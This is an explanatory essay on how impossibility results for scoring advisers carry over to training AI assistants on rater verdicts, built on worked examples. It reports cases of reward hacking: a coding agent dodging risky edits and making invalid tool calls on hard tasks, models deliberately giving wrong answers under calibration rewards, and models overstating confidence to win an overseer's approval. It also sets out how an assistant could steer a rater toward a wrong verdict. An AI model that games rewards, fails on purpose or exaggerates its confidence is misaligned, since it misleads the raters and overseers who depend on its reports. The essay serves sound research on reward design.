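# What decision-scoring impossibility results imply for training AI on rater verdicts

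## Rewarding an assistant when the rater it helps judges correctly

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output, a procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that kinds of output with higher rewards become more frequent. For an assistant that answers questions or writes code, part of the reward often comes from raters, who are people or models standing in for them. A rater reads a message from the assistant and gives a verdict.

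An older literature in economics and computer science studies the related problem of how to pay an expert whose advice decides what a client does. In the running example of *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company has to choose between solar and wind energy and needs a payment rule under which an expert earns the most by giving honest forecasts about both. Some of the results in this literature are impossibility theorems. Whether they apply to an assistant that advises a rater depends on what the training rewards and on how anyone learns the truth.

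### One training step

The rater must decide whether an answer is right, and the truth y is either "right" or "wrong". The assistant has a belief p, the probability that the answer is right given everything the assistant has computed about it. ("Belief" is shorthand for that number, and the argument doesn't depend on whether models believe things as people do.) The running example uses p = 0.7. The assistant sends the rater a message, which may be just a number, an argument or a list of things to check. The rater reads it and gives a verdict v. The reward is 1 if v = y and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy, which is the assistant's learned mapping from inputs to outputs.

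A verdict reward gives the assistant 1 when the rater it helps judges correctly. An approval reward gives 1 whenever the rater says "right", even if the answer is wrong. The two rewards are the same for every right answer, because the correct verdict is then "right", but different for every wrong answer.

Suppose the rater judges from the message alone and approves with probability h. The approval reward then averages h. If the assistant believes the answer is right with probability 0.7, the verdict reward averages 0.7h + 0.3(1 − h), or 0.3 + 0.4h. Both rewards rise with h, so they favour the same messages when the answer is probably right. At a belief of 0.3, the verdict reward averages 0.7 − 0.4h, which falls as h rises, while the approval reward still increases.

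Approval rewards are in commercial use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If a is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) on average, which is positive exactly when a is above 0.25. The correctness of the code affects the reward only so far as programmers notice mistakes before accepting a suggestion.

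Rewards for correct human verdicts are rarer. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, built one for a task in which people judge whether a short text was written by a person or an AI. The assistant gives hints ("look for...") but doesn't state a conclusion. With hints from untrained models, volunteers were right in 51.3% of about 21,000 decisions, barely above chance. The researchers could not test every candidate hint on a person during training, so they fitted a simulator to those decisions and rewarded the assistant according to the simulator's probability of a correct human verdict. In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with the trained hints, compared with 51.0% with hints trained on an AI judge's preferences. This is decent evidence that rewarding correct verdicts improves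 them, at least on this task. The experiment did not measure whether the hints conveyed how sure the model was.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, uses both kinds of reward. Its baseline is an approval reward, which rewards a model for the share of the judge's votes that call its solution correct. A side experiment used a verdict reward to train a critic, which was rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict on a solution it had not written, whether by defending the solution or refuting it. The critic's reward rose, but slowly. A critic trained simply to classify the solutions did reasonably well, so the model was able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway for the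 critic to learn much from its verdicts.

### Scoring rules

Suppose someone wants a forecaster's honest probability that tomorrow will be sunny. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the forecaster's payment based on the stated probability and the actual weather. One obvious rule, which pays the probability the forecaster gave to the weather that occurred, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of sun is 0.7 and reports r expects a payment of 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is largest at r = 1.

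A scoring rule is proper if an honest report earns at least as much in expectation as any other report, and strictly proper if it earns more than every other report. Properness alone is a weak requirement. As Chen and colleagues point out, a flat payment of $5 is proper, since no report earns more than an honest one, but it gives no incentive to be accurate.

The quadratic score is strictly proper. It equals twice the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The calculations below are for an assistant that believes an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right.

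| Reported probability | Score if the answer is right | Score if it is wrong | Expected score at belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Hedging to 0.5 gives up the chance of a good score, and claiming certainty risks a bad one. With two outcomes, reporting r when the belief is p lowers the expected score by exactly 2(r − p)² compared with reporting p, so the loss is slight for small distortions but grows quickly as they get larger.

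A verdict reward can be read as a scoring rule, even though the assistant need not state a probability. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates an equivalence that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage: a scoring rule is proper exactly when it equals the payoff of someone who takes the report at face value and acts on it in the best way. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) uses the same construction to turn any decision payoff into a proper score.

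Now suppose the assistant earns 1 for a correct verdict, and the rater says "right" whenever the reported probability exceeds 0.5. If the assistant's honest probability is 0.7, any report above 0.5 earns it 0.7 on average and any report below 0.5 earns it 0.3. No report earns more than the honest one, so the rule is proper. It is not strictly proper, because reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn just as much as 0.7. Applying the equivalence to a rater in training is an inference; neither paper discusses it. Whether the rule is proper also depends on how well the rater uses the report. If the rater says "right" only for reports above 0.9, an honest report of 0.7 earns 0.3 on average, while a false report of 0.95 earns 0.7.

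Trainers can reward an assistant for more than the rater's verdict. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write paragraphs that include statements of confidence. A reader then forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so if the training fully succeeds, the reader forecasts the true probability, not just a probability on the correct side of one half.

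Shu and colleagues also used a logarithm. Their stated objective is a plain 0-or-1 reward, but in training they used one plus the logarithm of the simulated chance of a correct verdict, with a floor at −5. They note that this punishes hints that leave few people correct more heavily than a linear reward would. It also changes which hint scores best when the model is unsure, though they do not draw that consequence. Suppose the model believes one verdict is correct with probability 0.7. Under the plain reward, a hint that leads 99% of people to that verdict averages about 0.70, while a hint that splits them 70 to 30 averages 0.58. Under the logarithmic reward, the one-sided hint averages about −0.39 and the split about 0.39, because the share of people who choose a verdict is in effect scored as a reported probability.

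### Advice that settles the action

Nobody acts on the forecast in the weather example, but a rater acts on the adviser's report. A decision rule specifies how the action depends on the report. A deterministic rule assigns a single action to each report, as when a rater approves every answer the adviser rates above one half. A full-support rule gives every action some chance, as when the rater approves each of those answers with 95% probability and otherwise rejects it.

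A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so any forecast can be checked against what happens. Advice that determines the action also determines which outcome anyone observes. The adviser can therefore raise its score by steering the decision towards an outcome that fits its report, and its claims about the actions not taken go untested.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) concludes that simply applying an ordinary proper scoring rule to such advice does not produce truthful reports. Chen and colleagues therefore use a decision scoring rule, a formula for scoring an adviser whose report also affects the action. Besides the forecast and the outcome, it takes in the action chosen and the probability the decision rule gave each action. Strict properness is then a property of the decision rule and the scoring rule together, and the impossibility theorems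 concern pairs whose decision rule is deterministic.

### How the truth comes to light

The formula "1 if v = y" can be computed only if somebody finds out y. Training arrangements differ more on whether this happens than on anything else that matters here.

**Known answers.** The trainer knows the correct answer to every question before the rater sees it, as when a teaching assistant helps a marker grade arithmetic homework that already has an answer key. In Shu and colleagues' study, the human texts came from Reddit posts older than ChatGPT and a model wrote the AI versions, so each label was known before any participant gave a verdict. Band and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where the answer, given the question, does not depend on the assistant's text. The verdict determines the assistant's reward but does not affect whether the trainer can check the verdict.

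In the **truth on acceptance** case, the truth comes to light only if the rater says yes. For example, an assistant might advise a programmer on whether to merge a change into a working program. If the programmer merges it, people run the code and its faults show up in use. If not, the request is closed and nobody learns whether the change would have worked. The verdict affects whether anyone discovers a bug, but not whether the change contains one.

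Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it for human decisions that AI might assist, where the data for judging a new system come from the decisions one hopes to improve. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give the usual examples. A bank sees repayment only on loans it grants, and a court sees reoffending only among defendants it releases. In their formal setup, a model scores each applicant and accepts everyone at or above a threshold, and outcomes are known only for those it accepts.

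They also show how wrong a model can become when it is trained only on the cases it accepts. In their toy population, 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another, and everyone in both would turn out well. The model has a single setting, which can raise its estimate for the small group only by lowering it for the large one, and it accepts only the small group. If all outcomes were observed, the best setting would give everyone a success probability of one half. But everyone in the small group succeeds, so retraining on accepted cases alone pushes the setting as far as it will go, until the model predicts almost certain failure for the large group. The data it collects can't correct this error because it includes no one from the large group.

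A trainer using a verdict reward under these conditions has to decide what a rejection earns. Suppose an accepted right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The assistant then always expects more from acceptance than from rejection. Even if it believes its answer has only a 0.2 chance of being right, it expects 0.2 from acceptance and 0 from rejection. If an accepted wrong answer instead earns −1, the expected reward from acceptance is 2p − 1, where p is the assistant's belief that its answer is right. This is 0.4 when p is 0.7 and negative when p is below 0.5.

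Cursor found the opposite distortion in its coding agent, Composer, which it trains on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Earlier, the trainers had discarded every example with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. In both cases, the model benefited by handling hard tasks in ways that kept bad outcomes from counting against it. The comparison with merging is loose, because the model's own output, rather than a reviewer's refusal, prevented the outcome from being observed.

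Sometimes nobody establishes the truth, and another judge's opinion is used as the label instead. For example, when no one has time to check a summary against a long report, a second reader says whether it seems faithful. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics to study this arrangement so that they could measure correctness with an answer key that the training never used. In their baseline, reward on held-out problems kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

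The difficulty here arises before any question of decision rules. A strictly proper score guarantees that honesty is optimal only if the report cannot change the label, and here the assistant's report can influence the rater's verdict. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, states the requirement as a rule that a report may inform the decision but "must not write its own answer key". In the paper's example, the label is a fair coin flip and the adviser is rewarded with a version of the quadratic score. If reporting 1/2 + ε, for a small ε, also raises the label's probability by ε, the false report scores ε² more than the honest one.

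The scoring theorems assume that any observed outcome is the real one. They therefore apply to AI training when the answers are known or when the truth is revealed on acceptance, but not when a stand-in judge supplies the outcome, so the rest of the argument omits that case. In the first two cases, does rewarding the assistant for a correct verdict make an honest message earn the highest reward? If so, is the message honest about the probability of 0.7, or only about which verdict is more likely to be correct?

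## The case that the impossibility carries over

Nobody can test advice about an option that nobody tries, so it is hard to reward an expert for being honest about it. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) proves that if a client's choice follows predictably from an expert's report, no payment formula makes full honesty strictly better for the expert than every other report. Extending the theorem from a client and an expert to a rater and an assistant takes a further argument, which can succeed even in some cases where the trainer knows the right answer.

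### The theorem and its proof

In Othman and Sandholm's model, a client chooses one of several actions, each of which would either succeed or fail. An expert first reports a probability of success for every action. The client then uses a deterministic decision rule, which the expert knows in advance, to choose an action. Both see whether that action succeeds. The expert's payment may depend on this outcome and on anything in the report, and the expert has no other stake in the choice.

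Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, restate and extend the result. One of their examples is a television network with room for one new show. The network can ask an expert how likely each candidate is to draw ten million viewers, but it will see ratings only for the show it airs.

Suppose the network airs whichever show gets the higher forecast, and consider two possible experts. Both give show X a 0.7 chance of reaching ten million viewers, but the first gives show Y a 0.4 chance and the second gives it 0.2. X airs after either report, and the experts agree about X, so each report has the same average payment for both of them. Let u be the average payment for the report with 0.4 and v the average payment for the report with 0.2. Honesty is strictly best for the first expert only if u > v and for the second only if v > u, so it can't be strictly best for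 both.

The proof doesn't depend on the details of the payment formula, so changing the formula can't avoid the result. Every deterministic rule allows some pair of beliefs like this one. Chen and Kash show that the same contradiction follows for a randomised rule if it ever gives an action zero probability and the forecast for that action can change without altering the client's probability of choosing any action. For markets in which several experts revise a shared forecast in turn, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that strict honesty requires a full-support rule, meaning one that always gives every action some chance of being chosen.

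The problem looks limited so far, because the network airs X and has an honest forecast for it, and only the forecast for Y is unreliable. Othman and Sandholm therefore also studied a weaker goal they call quasi-strict properness. An honest report must earn at least as much as any other, and any report that earns the same amount must be honest about the action the client takes. Chen and Kash amended the definition to allow for ties. If an expert's honest forecast is 0.5 for both shows, their version permits the expert to report 0.4 for one of them, which loses nothing because the other show then airs and its forecast is accurate.

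### When lying about one option pays

Even the weaker goal rules out many scores. Suppose the expert gave the chosen action a probability p, and receives f(p) if it succeeds and g(p) if it fails. An honest expert then averages

h(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p).

The value to the expert of an action with success probability p is h. If the expert's ranking of the actions by h differs from the client's ranking, the expert has a reason to mislead the client.

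Othman and Sandholm derive one condition from the boundary at which the decision rule switches between two actions. An expert whose beliefs lie exactly on the boundary must expect the same payment from both actions. Otherwise, an expert whose beliefs fall just on the less profitable side can earn more by misreporting slightly, so that the rule picks the other action. Suppose a client keeps its current supplier unless the expert rates a rival at least 0.1 more likely to deliver, and pays the expert by the quadratic score. The expert believes the current supplier has a 0.6 chance of delivering and the rival 0.69. An honest report leaves the current supplier in place and earns 0.52 on average. Reporting 0.70 for the rival makes the client switch and earns about 0.572, because overstating the probability by 0.01 lowers the expected payment by only 0.0002.

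A client who takes the action with the highest forecast switches where two forecasts are equal, so this client passes the boundary test. But for this client, quasi-strict properness also requires h to rise with p from 0 to 1, so that the expert, like the client, does better when success is more likely. A symmetric score can't meet this requirement because it treats an accurately forecast failure exactly like an accurately forecast success. This makes h(p) equal to h(1 − p), so an action with a 0.25 chance of success is worth as much to the expert as one with a 0.75 chance. Since a strictly proper score also makes h strictly convex, the action worth least to the expert is the one with a 0.5 chance, whose outcome is hardest to predict. Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric score, such as the quadratic or logarithmic score, is quasi-strictly proper for this client.

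Symmetric scores would suit a client who wants a predictable outcome, whether success or failure, because they give the expert the same preference. Such a client takes the action whose probability of success is farthest from 0.5. Chen and Kash call this a strange rule and show that quasi-strict scores exist for it.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the client has two actions with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The expert's score is one plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. If the expert reports honestly, the client takes the better action and the expert scores 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.7. If the expert instead reports 0.1 for the better action and an honest 0.25 for the other, the client takes the worse action and the expert averages 0.25(1 + log 0.25) + 0.75(1 + log 0.75), or about 0.756. The false forecast halves the client's chance of success,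 and it concerns an action the client will not take. An asymmetric score can fix this example, but the theorem about strict honesty still holds.

Paying experts for improving a forecast gives them another reason to lie. In Chen and colleagues' solar and wind example, the company will invest in whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Earlier experts gave solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but puts solar at only 1/3. The company pays this expert the quadratic score of the new forecast for the chosen investment, minus the score of the old one.

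An honest expert lowers solar to 1/3. The company then picks wind, and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company picks solar. The corrected solar forecast scores 1/9 if there is a profit and 7/9 if there is a loss, while the old forecast scores 7/9 and 1/9. The expert therefore expects

(1/3)(1/9 − 7/9) + (2/3)(7/9 − 1/9) = 2/9.

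The expert is rewarded for an accurate warning about solar only if the company invests in solar. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm found similar manipulations in markets under every score designed for a client who takes whichever action looks best, including scores that work with a single expert.

An AI trainer could create the same problem by rewarding an assistant for how much its stated confidence improves on the rater's first estimate. Subtracting a baseline is harmless if the baseline stays the same whatever the assistant writes, but this baseline depends on which option the rater chooses, and the assistant influences that choice.

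### When only accepted answers are tried

The theorem applies most directly where the truth is revealed only on acceptance. Della Penna applies it to language models that give paid advice in ordinary prose, where the client deterministically follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action. Extending this from paid advice to a training reward is an inference, but a small one, since the reward serves the same function as the payment.

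Suppose an assistant describes several possible fixes for a bug, and a reviewer merges the one the assistant rates highest and discards the rest. By the theorem, no reward computed from the assistant's message and the merged fix's performance can make honesty about the discarded fixes strictly better than every alternative.

The difficulty remains even with only one fix, which the reviewer either merges or rejects. Suppose the reviewer merges it whenever the assistant's stated probability p that it works is above 0.5. The trainer scores a merged fix with the quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² if the fix works and g(p) = 1 − p² if it fails. Then h(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). After a rejection the trainer has no outcome to score, so the reward must be a constant c.

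Whether honest reporting earns the most depends on c. At a belief of 0.7, an honest report leads to a merge and earns 0.79. If c is 0.8, the assistant does better by reporting a low number and having a probably good fix rejected. If c is 0.7, the assistant can gain by overstating its belief. An honest report on a fix with only a 0.1 chance of working earns 0.7, but a report of 0.51 gets the fix merged and earns about 0.74. The boundary condition gives c = h(0.5) = 0.75, and honesty then earns at least as much as any other report. Even so, reports of 0.4 and 0.01 both earn 0.75, so training gives the assistant no reason to distinguish a fix with a 0.4 chance of working from one with almost no chance.

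In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which people learned outcomes in this one-sided way. A chatbot had access to the features of an online shop's products, while customers had to ask it whether a product met a requirement such as 8K resolution. The 200 participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy, and again later. In between, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but non-buyers learned nothing more.

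The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings that a simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome. They measured how well customers did on a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1 and no purchase as 0. Customers averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. This is good evidence that feedback after the outcome improves advice about the things people buy, but much weaker evidence about advice not to buy. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that nothing suitable is in stock, the customer leaves without finding out, and the visit scores 0, just as it would if nothing suitable had been available.

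### When the trainer knows the answer but scores only the choice

Knowing the right answer helps the trainer only to the extent that the reward uses it. Suppose a question has three candidate answers, A, B and C, exactly one of which is right, and the trainer knows which. The assistant gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02. It argues for one answer and states its confidence in it, and the rater chooses whichever answer the assistant argues for. The trainer applies f and g, as defined above, to the stated confidence in the chosen answer and ignores the other two answers.

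| Answer the rater chooses | Confidence the assistant states | Average reward | Chance the rater is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.7504 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9804 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.878 | 0.02 |

The assistant scores 0.75 if it helps honestly by arguing for A. It scores about 0.98 if it argues for C, because it can be almost certain that C is wrong and is rewarded for accurately predicting the rater's mistake.

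A rater who saw "0.02" beside the recommended answer would probably not choose it, so this manipulation works best if only the trainer sees the number. But the assistant can gain from manipulation even if the rater sees every number. In the last row of the table, the rater reads all three probabilities, requires them to add up to 1 and picks the answer with the largest. The assistant reports 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, so the rater picks C. Overstating its confidence in C reduces the assistant's reward by (0.34 − 0.02)², or about 0.10, but it still gets more reward than it would by helping.

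With two possible verdicts, the assistant is merely indifferent between misleading the rater and helping. In the running example, "right" has a probability of 0.7 and "wrong" has 0.3. Steering the rater to "right" and stating 0.7 earns 0.79, and so does steering the rater to "wrong" and stating 0.3. Honesty earns more if the assistant states probabilities for both verdicts that add up to 1 and the rater chooses the verdict with the larger one. The assistant can then get "wrong" chosen only by claiming a probability of at least 0.5 for it, which earns at most 0.75.

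Experiments with models that answer questions themselves show that models can learn to act on this incentive through training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warned that a model rewarded for well-calibrated confidence might give answers that are certain to be wrong, because it is easy to predict that they will fail. They proved that adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive under a quadratic penalty but not under the logarithmic score.

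Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained models with and without such a bonus. Their quadratic score without the bonus is f and g with 1 subtracted from each, so it creates the same incentives as the score in the table. On the easy questions in BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model trained on this score got about 0.03% right, compared with 95% when the reward was for correctness alone. The logarithmic score had the same effect. Tan and colleagues also state that, to avoid the problem, the average reward for an honest, calibrated answer must rise with the answer's chance of being correct, a condition they call "best effort". This is the requirement that h increase, which Othman and Sandholm had derived for clients who take the best-looking action.

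In another run they kept the bonus but doubled the quadratic penalty. In theory, deliberate failure then raises the expected reward only on questions where the model's chance of success is below one half. On reading questions with some source passages removed, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and just under 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under training for correctness alone. That pattern fits the theory. However, the same reward barely changed accuracy on BigMath but cut it to almost zero on a harder mathematics set. Evidently, a reward that favors deliberate failure doesn't always produce it, and Tan and colleagues leave open when it does.

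These models could write down a wrong answer themselves. An assistant would have to persuade a rater to choose one, which is harder if the rater knows the subject. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the incentive exists, but they can't show how often a rater would be misled.

Scoring reports against known outcomes can also fail to secure honesty when approval itself carries a reward. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes AI oversight in which a model reports its confidence, a strictly proper score rewards accuracy once the outcome is known, and the same report determines whether the model may act. Unlike Othman and Sandholm's expert, this model gains from approval. Suppose its belief is 0.7 and the threshold for approval is 0.75. Under the rescaled quadratic score, reporting 0.75 lowers its expected score by (0.05)², or 0.0025, so the model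 gains by exaggerating if approval is worth more than that.

Lovén and Tarkoma argue that the overseer creates this conflict. An overseer who wants to approve all the good cases and none of the bad ones must make approval depend sharply on the report. They prove that whenever this perfect screening is possible, the overseer's best approval rule makes honest reporting suboptimal for the model. A trainer who added an approval reward to a score for stated confidence would create the same conflict, even with an answer key for every question.

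### What makes a verdict reward behave this way

The plain verdict reward avoids the worst of these problems. Steering the rater to an answer that has probability p earns p on average, so in the three-answer case the assistant earns 0.5 by helping the rater choose A and only 0.02 by arguing for C. But all messages that lead to the same verdict still earn the same reward. As long as the rater still chooses A, the assistant can say that B is hopeless without losing any reward, even though B is nearly as likely as A. The proof about the shows X and Y applies here without change, with A as the show that airs and B as the one that doesn't.

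This result arises when the rater's verdict follows predictably from the message and the reward doesn't depend on the truth about anything the rater didn't choose. Othman and Sandholm's expert knows the decision rule in advance, but an assistant in training doesn't need to know the rater's. The algorithm reinforces messages that lead to rewarded verdicts, so the policy can come to fit the rater's habits.

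Real raters are less predictable than a formula because they know things the assistant doesn't and they make mistakes. If a rater occasionally chooses B after a message that favours A, a false claim about B has some chance of lowering the reward. But this accidental variation is a weak safeguard, because it may be rarest when the message is most persuasive. Deliberate variation is hard to arrange. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which takes up Othman and Sandholm's result for forecasts that guide a choice between actions, points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Similarly, a code reviewer would have trouble merging code that looks broken just to keep the assistant honest.

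The reward leaves out the other options for a different reason in each case. When people run only the code they merge, the trainer lacks the information needed to score claims about the code they don't merge. In the three-answer case, the trainer has that information because the answer key covers B and C as well as A, but the reward formula doesn't use it.

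## The case that known answers remove the impossibility

A television network that picks one of two shows to air never learns how the other would have done. But a trainer with an answer key knows the truth whichever verdict the rater gives. This is the main objection to extending the impossibility theorem from experts to assistants, and it is correct about what a trainer could reward. The plain verdict reward, however, uses very little of the key, and with some raters it gives the assistant an incentive to exaggerate.

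### One fact, whichever verdict

In Othman and Sandholm's model, each action has its own outcome, so whether show X draws ten million viewers is a separate fact from whether show Y does. But the verdicts "right" and "wrong" are competing opinions about a single fact, y. A trainer who knows y can score the assistant's stated probability without looking at the verdict.

The impossibility proof needs two experts with different beliefs who expect the same average payment from any report that gets X aired. Such experts exist because they can disagree about Y alone, and Y's ratings never affect the payment. Now try to build the same pair from two assistants, one that gives an answer a 0.7 chance of being right and one that gives it 0.9. The rater says "right" after either honest report, just as the network airs X after either forecast. But these assistants disagree about y, and the payment depends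 on y. Under the quadratic score they expect different amounts from the same report:

| Assistant's belief | Average score for reporting 0.7 | Average score for reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Each assistant earns strictly more from its own honest number, so the contradiction never arises.

The same remedy works for the question with three candidate answers, where the assistant gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02. When the trainer scored only the chosen answer, reporting 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 to steer the rater to C scored higher than honest reporting. If the trainer applies the quadratic score to all three probabilities, honest reporting averages about 0.48 and that report about 0.33. Dismissing B as hopeless, by reporting 0.98, 0 and 0.02, did not lower the verdict reward, but it averages only 0.02 under the quadratic score.

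The difference also has a geometric explanation. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* puts ordinary scoring rules and decision scoring into one model, in which the expected payoff of any fixed report is a linear function of the adviser's true belief, plus a constant. An honest adviser's expected payoff is then the upper edge of many straight lines or planes, which makes it convex. For honesty to be strictly the best strategy, that edge must curve in every direction. Under a deterministic decision rule, the payoff can't change with the belief about the discarded action, so the edge is flat in that direction whatever formula the client picks. A trainer with an answer key can choose a score that makes the edge curve in every direction.

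The objection depends more on having an answer key than on there being only one truth to find. Whether a bug fix works is also a single fact, but nobody finds out if the fix is rejected. The theorem therefore still applies when the truth is learned only after acceptance. The objection also doesn't extend to claims that the key doesn't cover. If the key records only whether a solution's final answer is right, it can't be used to score the assistant's claim that the fourth step is valid.

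### A forecaster, a mayor and the rain

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies a setting that is formally closer to a labelled question. A mayor planning a ceremony asks a forecaster for the probability of rain. If it exceeds a threshold, she rents a banquet hall, and otherwise she uses the town park. Her choice doesn't affect the weather, and she sees the weather either way. In Othman and Sandholm's model, and later Chen and Kash's, each decision depends on a different variable, which is observed only if the client takes that decision. Boutilier notes that the resulting difficulties do not arise in his setting. If y replaces rain and the verdict replaces the venue, his model describes a rater judging a question whose answer the trainer holds. That substitution is an inference, since Boutilier wrote about human experts.

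Boutilier studies an expert who cares about the decision. For example, the forecaster may be related to the hall's owner and get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. His compensation rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The deduction cancels the kickback, leaving the score as the only incentive. He proves that every proper compensation rule has this form, and that the rule is strictly proper exactly when the underlying score is.

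The mayor's main difficulty is finding out the size of the kickback. Boutilier shows that if she knows each of the forecaster's possible gains to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. A trainer has less difficulty, at least to the extent that the reward alone shapes the assistant, because the trainer wrote the reward. If the trainer had added a bonus of 0.1 for approval, Boutilier's rule would deduct 0.1 after every approval, which has the same effect as never adding the bonus.

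Boutilier also considers an expert who wants exactly the decision the client would want. In the 2012 conference version of the paper, he observes that such an expert needs no compensation. Honesty is optimal without payment, though not strictly, because the expert can lie without loss as long as the lie doesn't change the decision. An assistant trained on a verdict reward is in this position if the rater says "right" exactly when the reported probability is above one half. The assistant and the rater both do best when the verdict is correct, and neither loses anything if the assistant calls a 0.7 chance a certainty.

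### How the rater turns confidence into a verdict

That favorable case depends on the rater's threshold. At a belief of 0.7, if the rater says "right" with probability h, the verdict reward averages 0.3 + 0.4h, so the assistant's message affects the reward only by changing h.

| How the rater decides | Average reward for an honest 0.7 | Average reward for claimed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Says "right" if the report exceeds 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
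| Does the same, but gives the opposite verdict 5% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Says "right" with probability equal to the report | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Says "right" only if the report exceeds 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With a firm threshold of one half, the verdict reward is proper but not strictly proper, so reporting honestly and claiming certainty earn the same expected reward. Occasional slips lower both rewards equally, so they remain equal.

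A rater who says "right" with probability equal to the stated confidence rewards exaggeration. If the AI honestly reports 0.7, the rater says "right" with probability 0.7 and "wrong" with probability 0.3, so the verdict is correct with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the AI claims certainty instead, the rater always says "right", and the verdict is correct with probability 0.70. Averaged over the rater's randomness, a report of r earns r if the answer is right and 1 − r if it is wrong, which is the same naive payment that rewarded the weather forecaster for exaggerating.

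The same result holds without matching, as long as the chance of acceptance keeps rising with the stated confidence. Claiming certainty is then the best report for every belief above one half, and claiming zero is best for every belief below it. People plausibly behave this way, since a hesitant message should leave more of them unconvinced. A group of raters can produce the same effect even if each rater is perfectly predictable. If 70% of them accept after "probably right" and all of them accept after "certainly right", the assistant's average reward is again 0.58 for the first message and 0.70 for the second. A model used in place of the rater would behave similarly if the trainer sampled its verdict from the probabilities it computed.

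In Chen and Kash's theorem, a full-support decision rule, which gives every action some chance of being taken, makes strict honesty possible when outcomes are hidden. The client sometimes takes an action that looks worse, sees its outcome, and adjusts the expert's payment for how likely the client was to take it. With an answer key, no outcome is hidden, so randomness in the rater's verdicts only lets the assistant raise the chance of the likely verdict by sounding more confident. The theorem is therefore no reason to think a less predictable rater is safer when the answers are known.

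Adding a proper score to the verdict reward reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. Boutilier briefly suggests that a client who chooses at random, with better decisions more likely, can get truthful forecasts if the score penalises lies steeply enough. With the confidence-matching rater, a steeper penalty makes reports only approximately truthful. If the trainer rewards the model with the verdict reward plus k times the quadratic score, the best report at a belief of 0.7 is 0.7 + 0.1/k, which is 0.8 when k is 1 and 0.71 when k is 10. A small lie barely lowers the expected quadratic score, while the gain from a more decisive rater grows in proportion to the lie. For exact honesty, the trainer must subtract the verdict reward, as the compensation rule prescribes, and score the probability alone.

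### Right-or-wrong grading and guessing

Language models already face a version of this incentive when they answer questions themselves. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep producing plausible falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. Under binary grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. Whatever the model believes, some answer has a positive chance of being correct, so abstaining is never the best response. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

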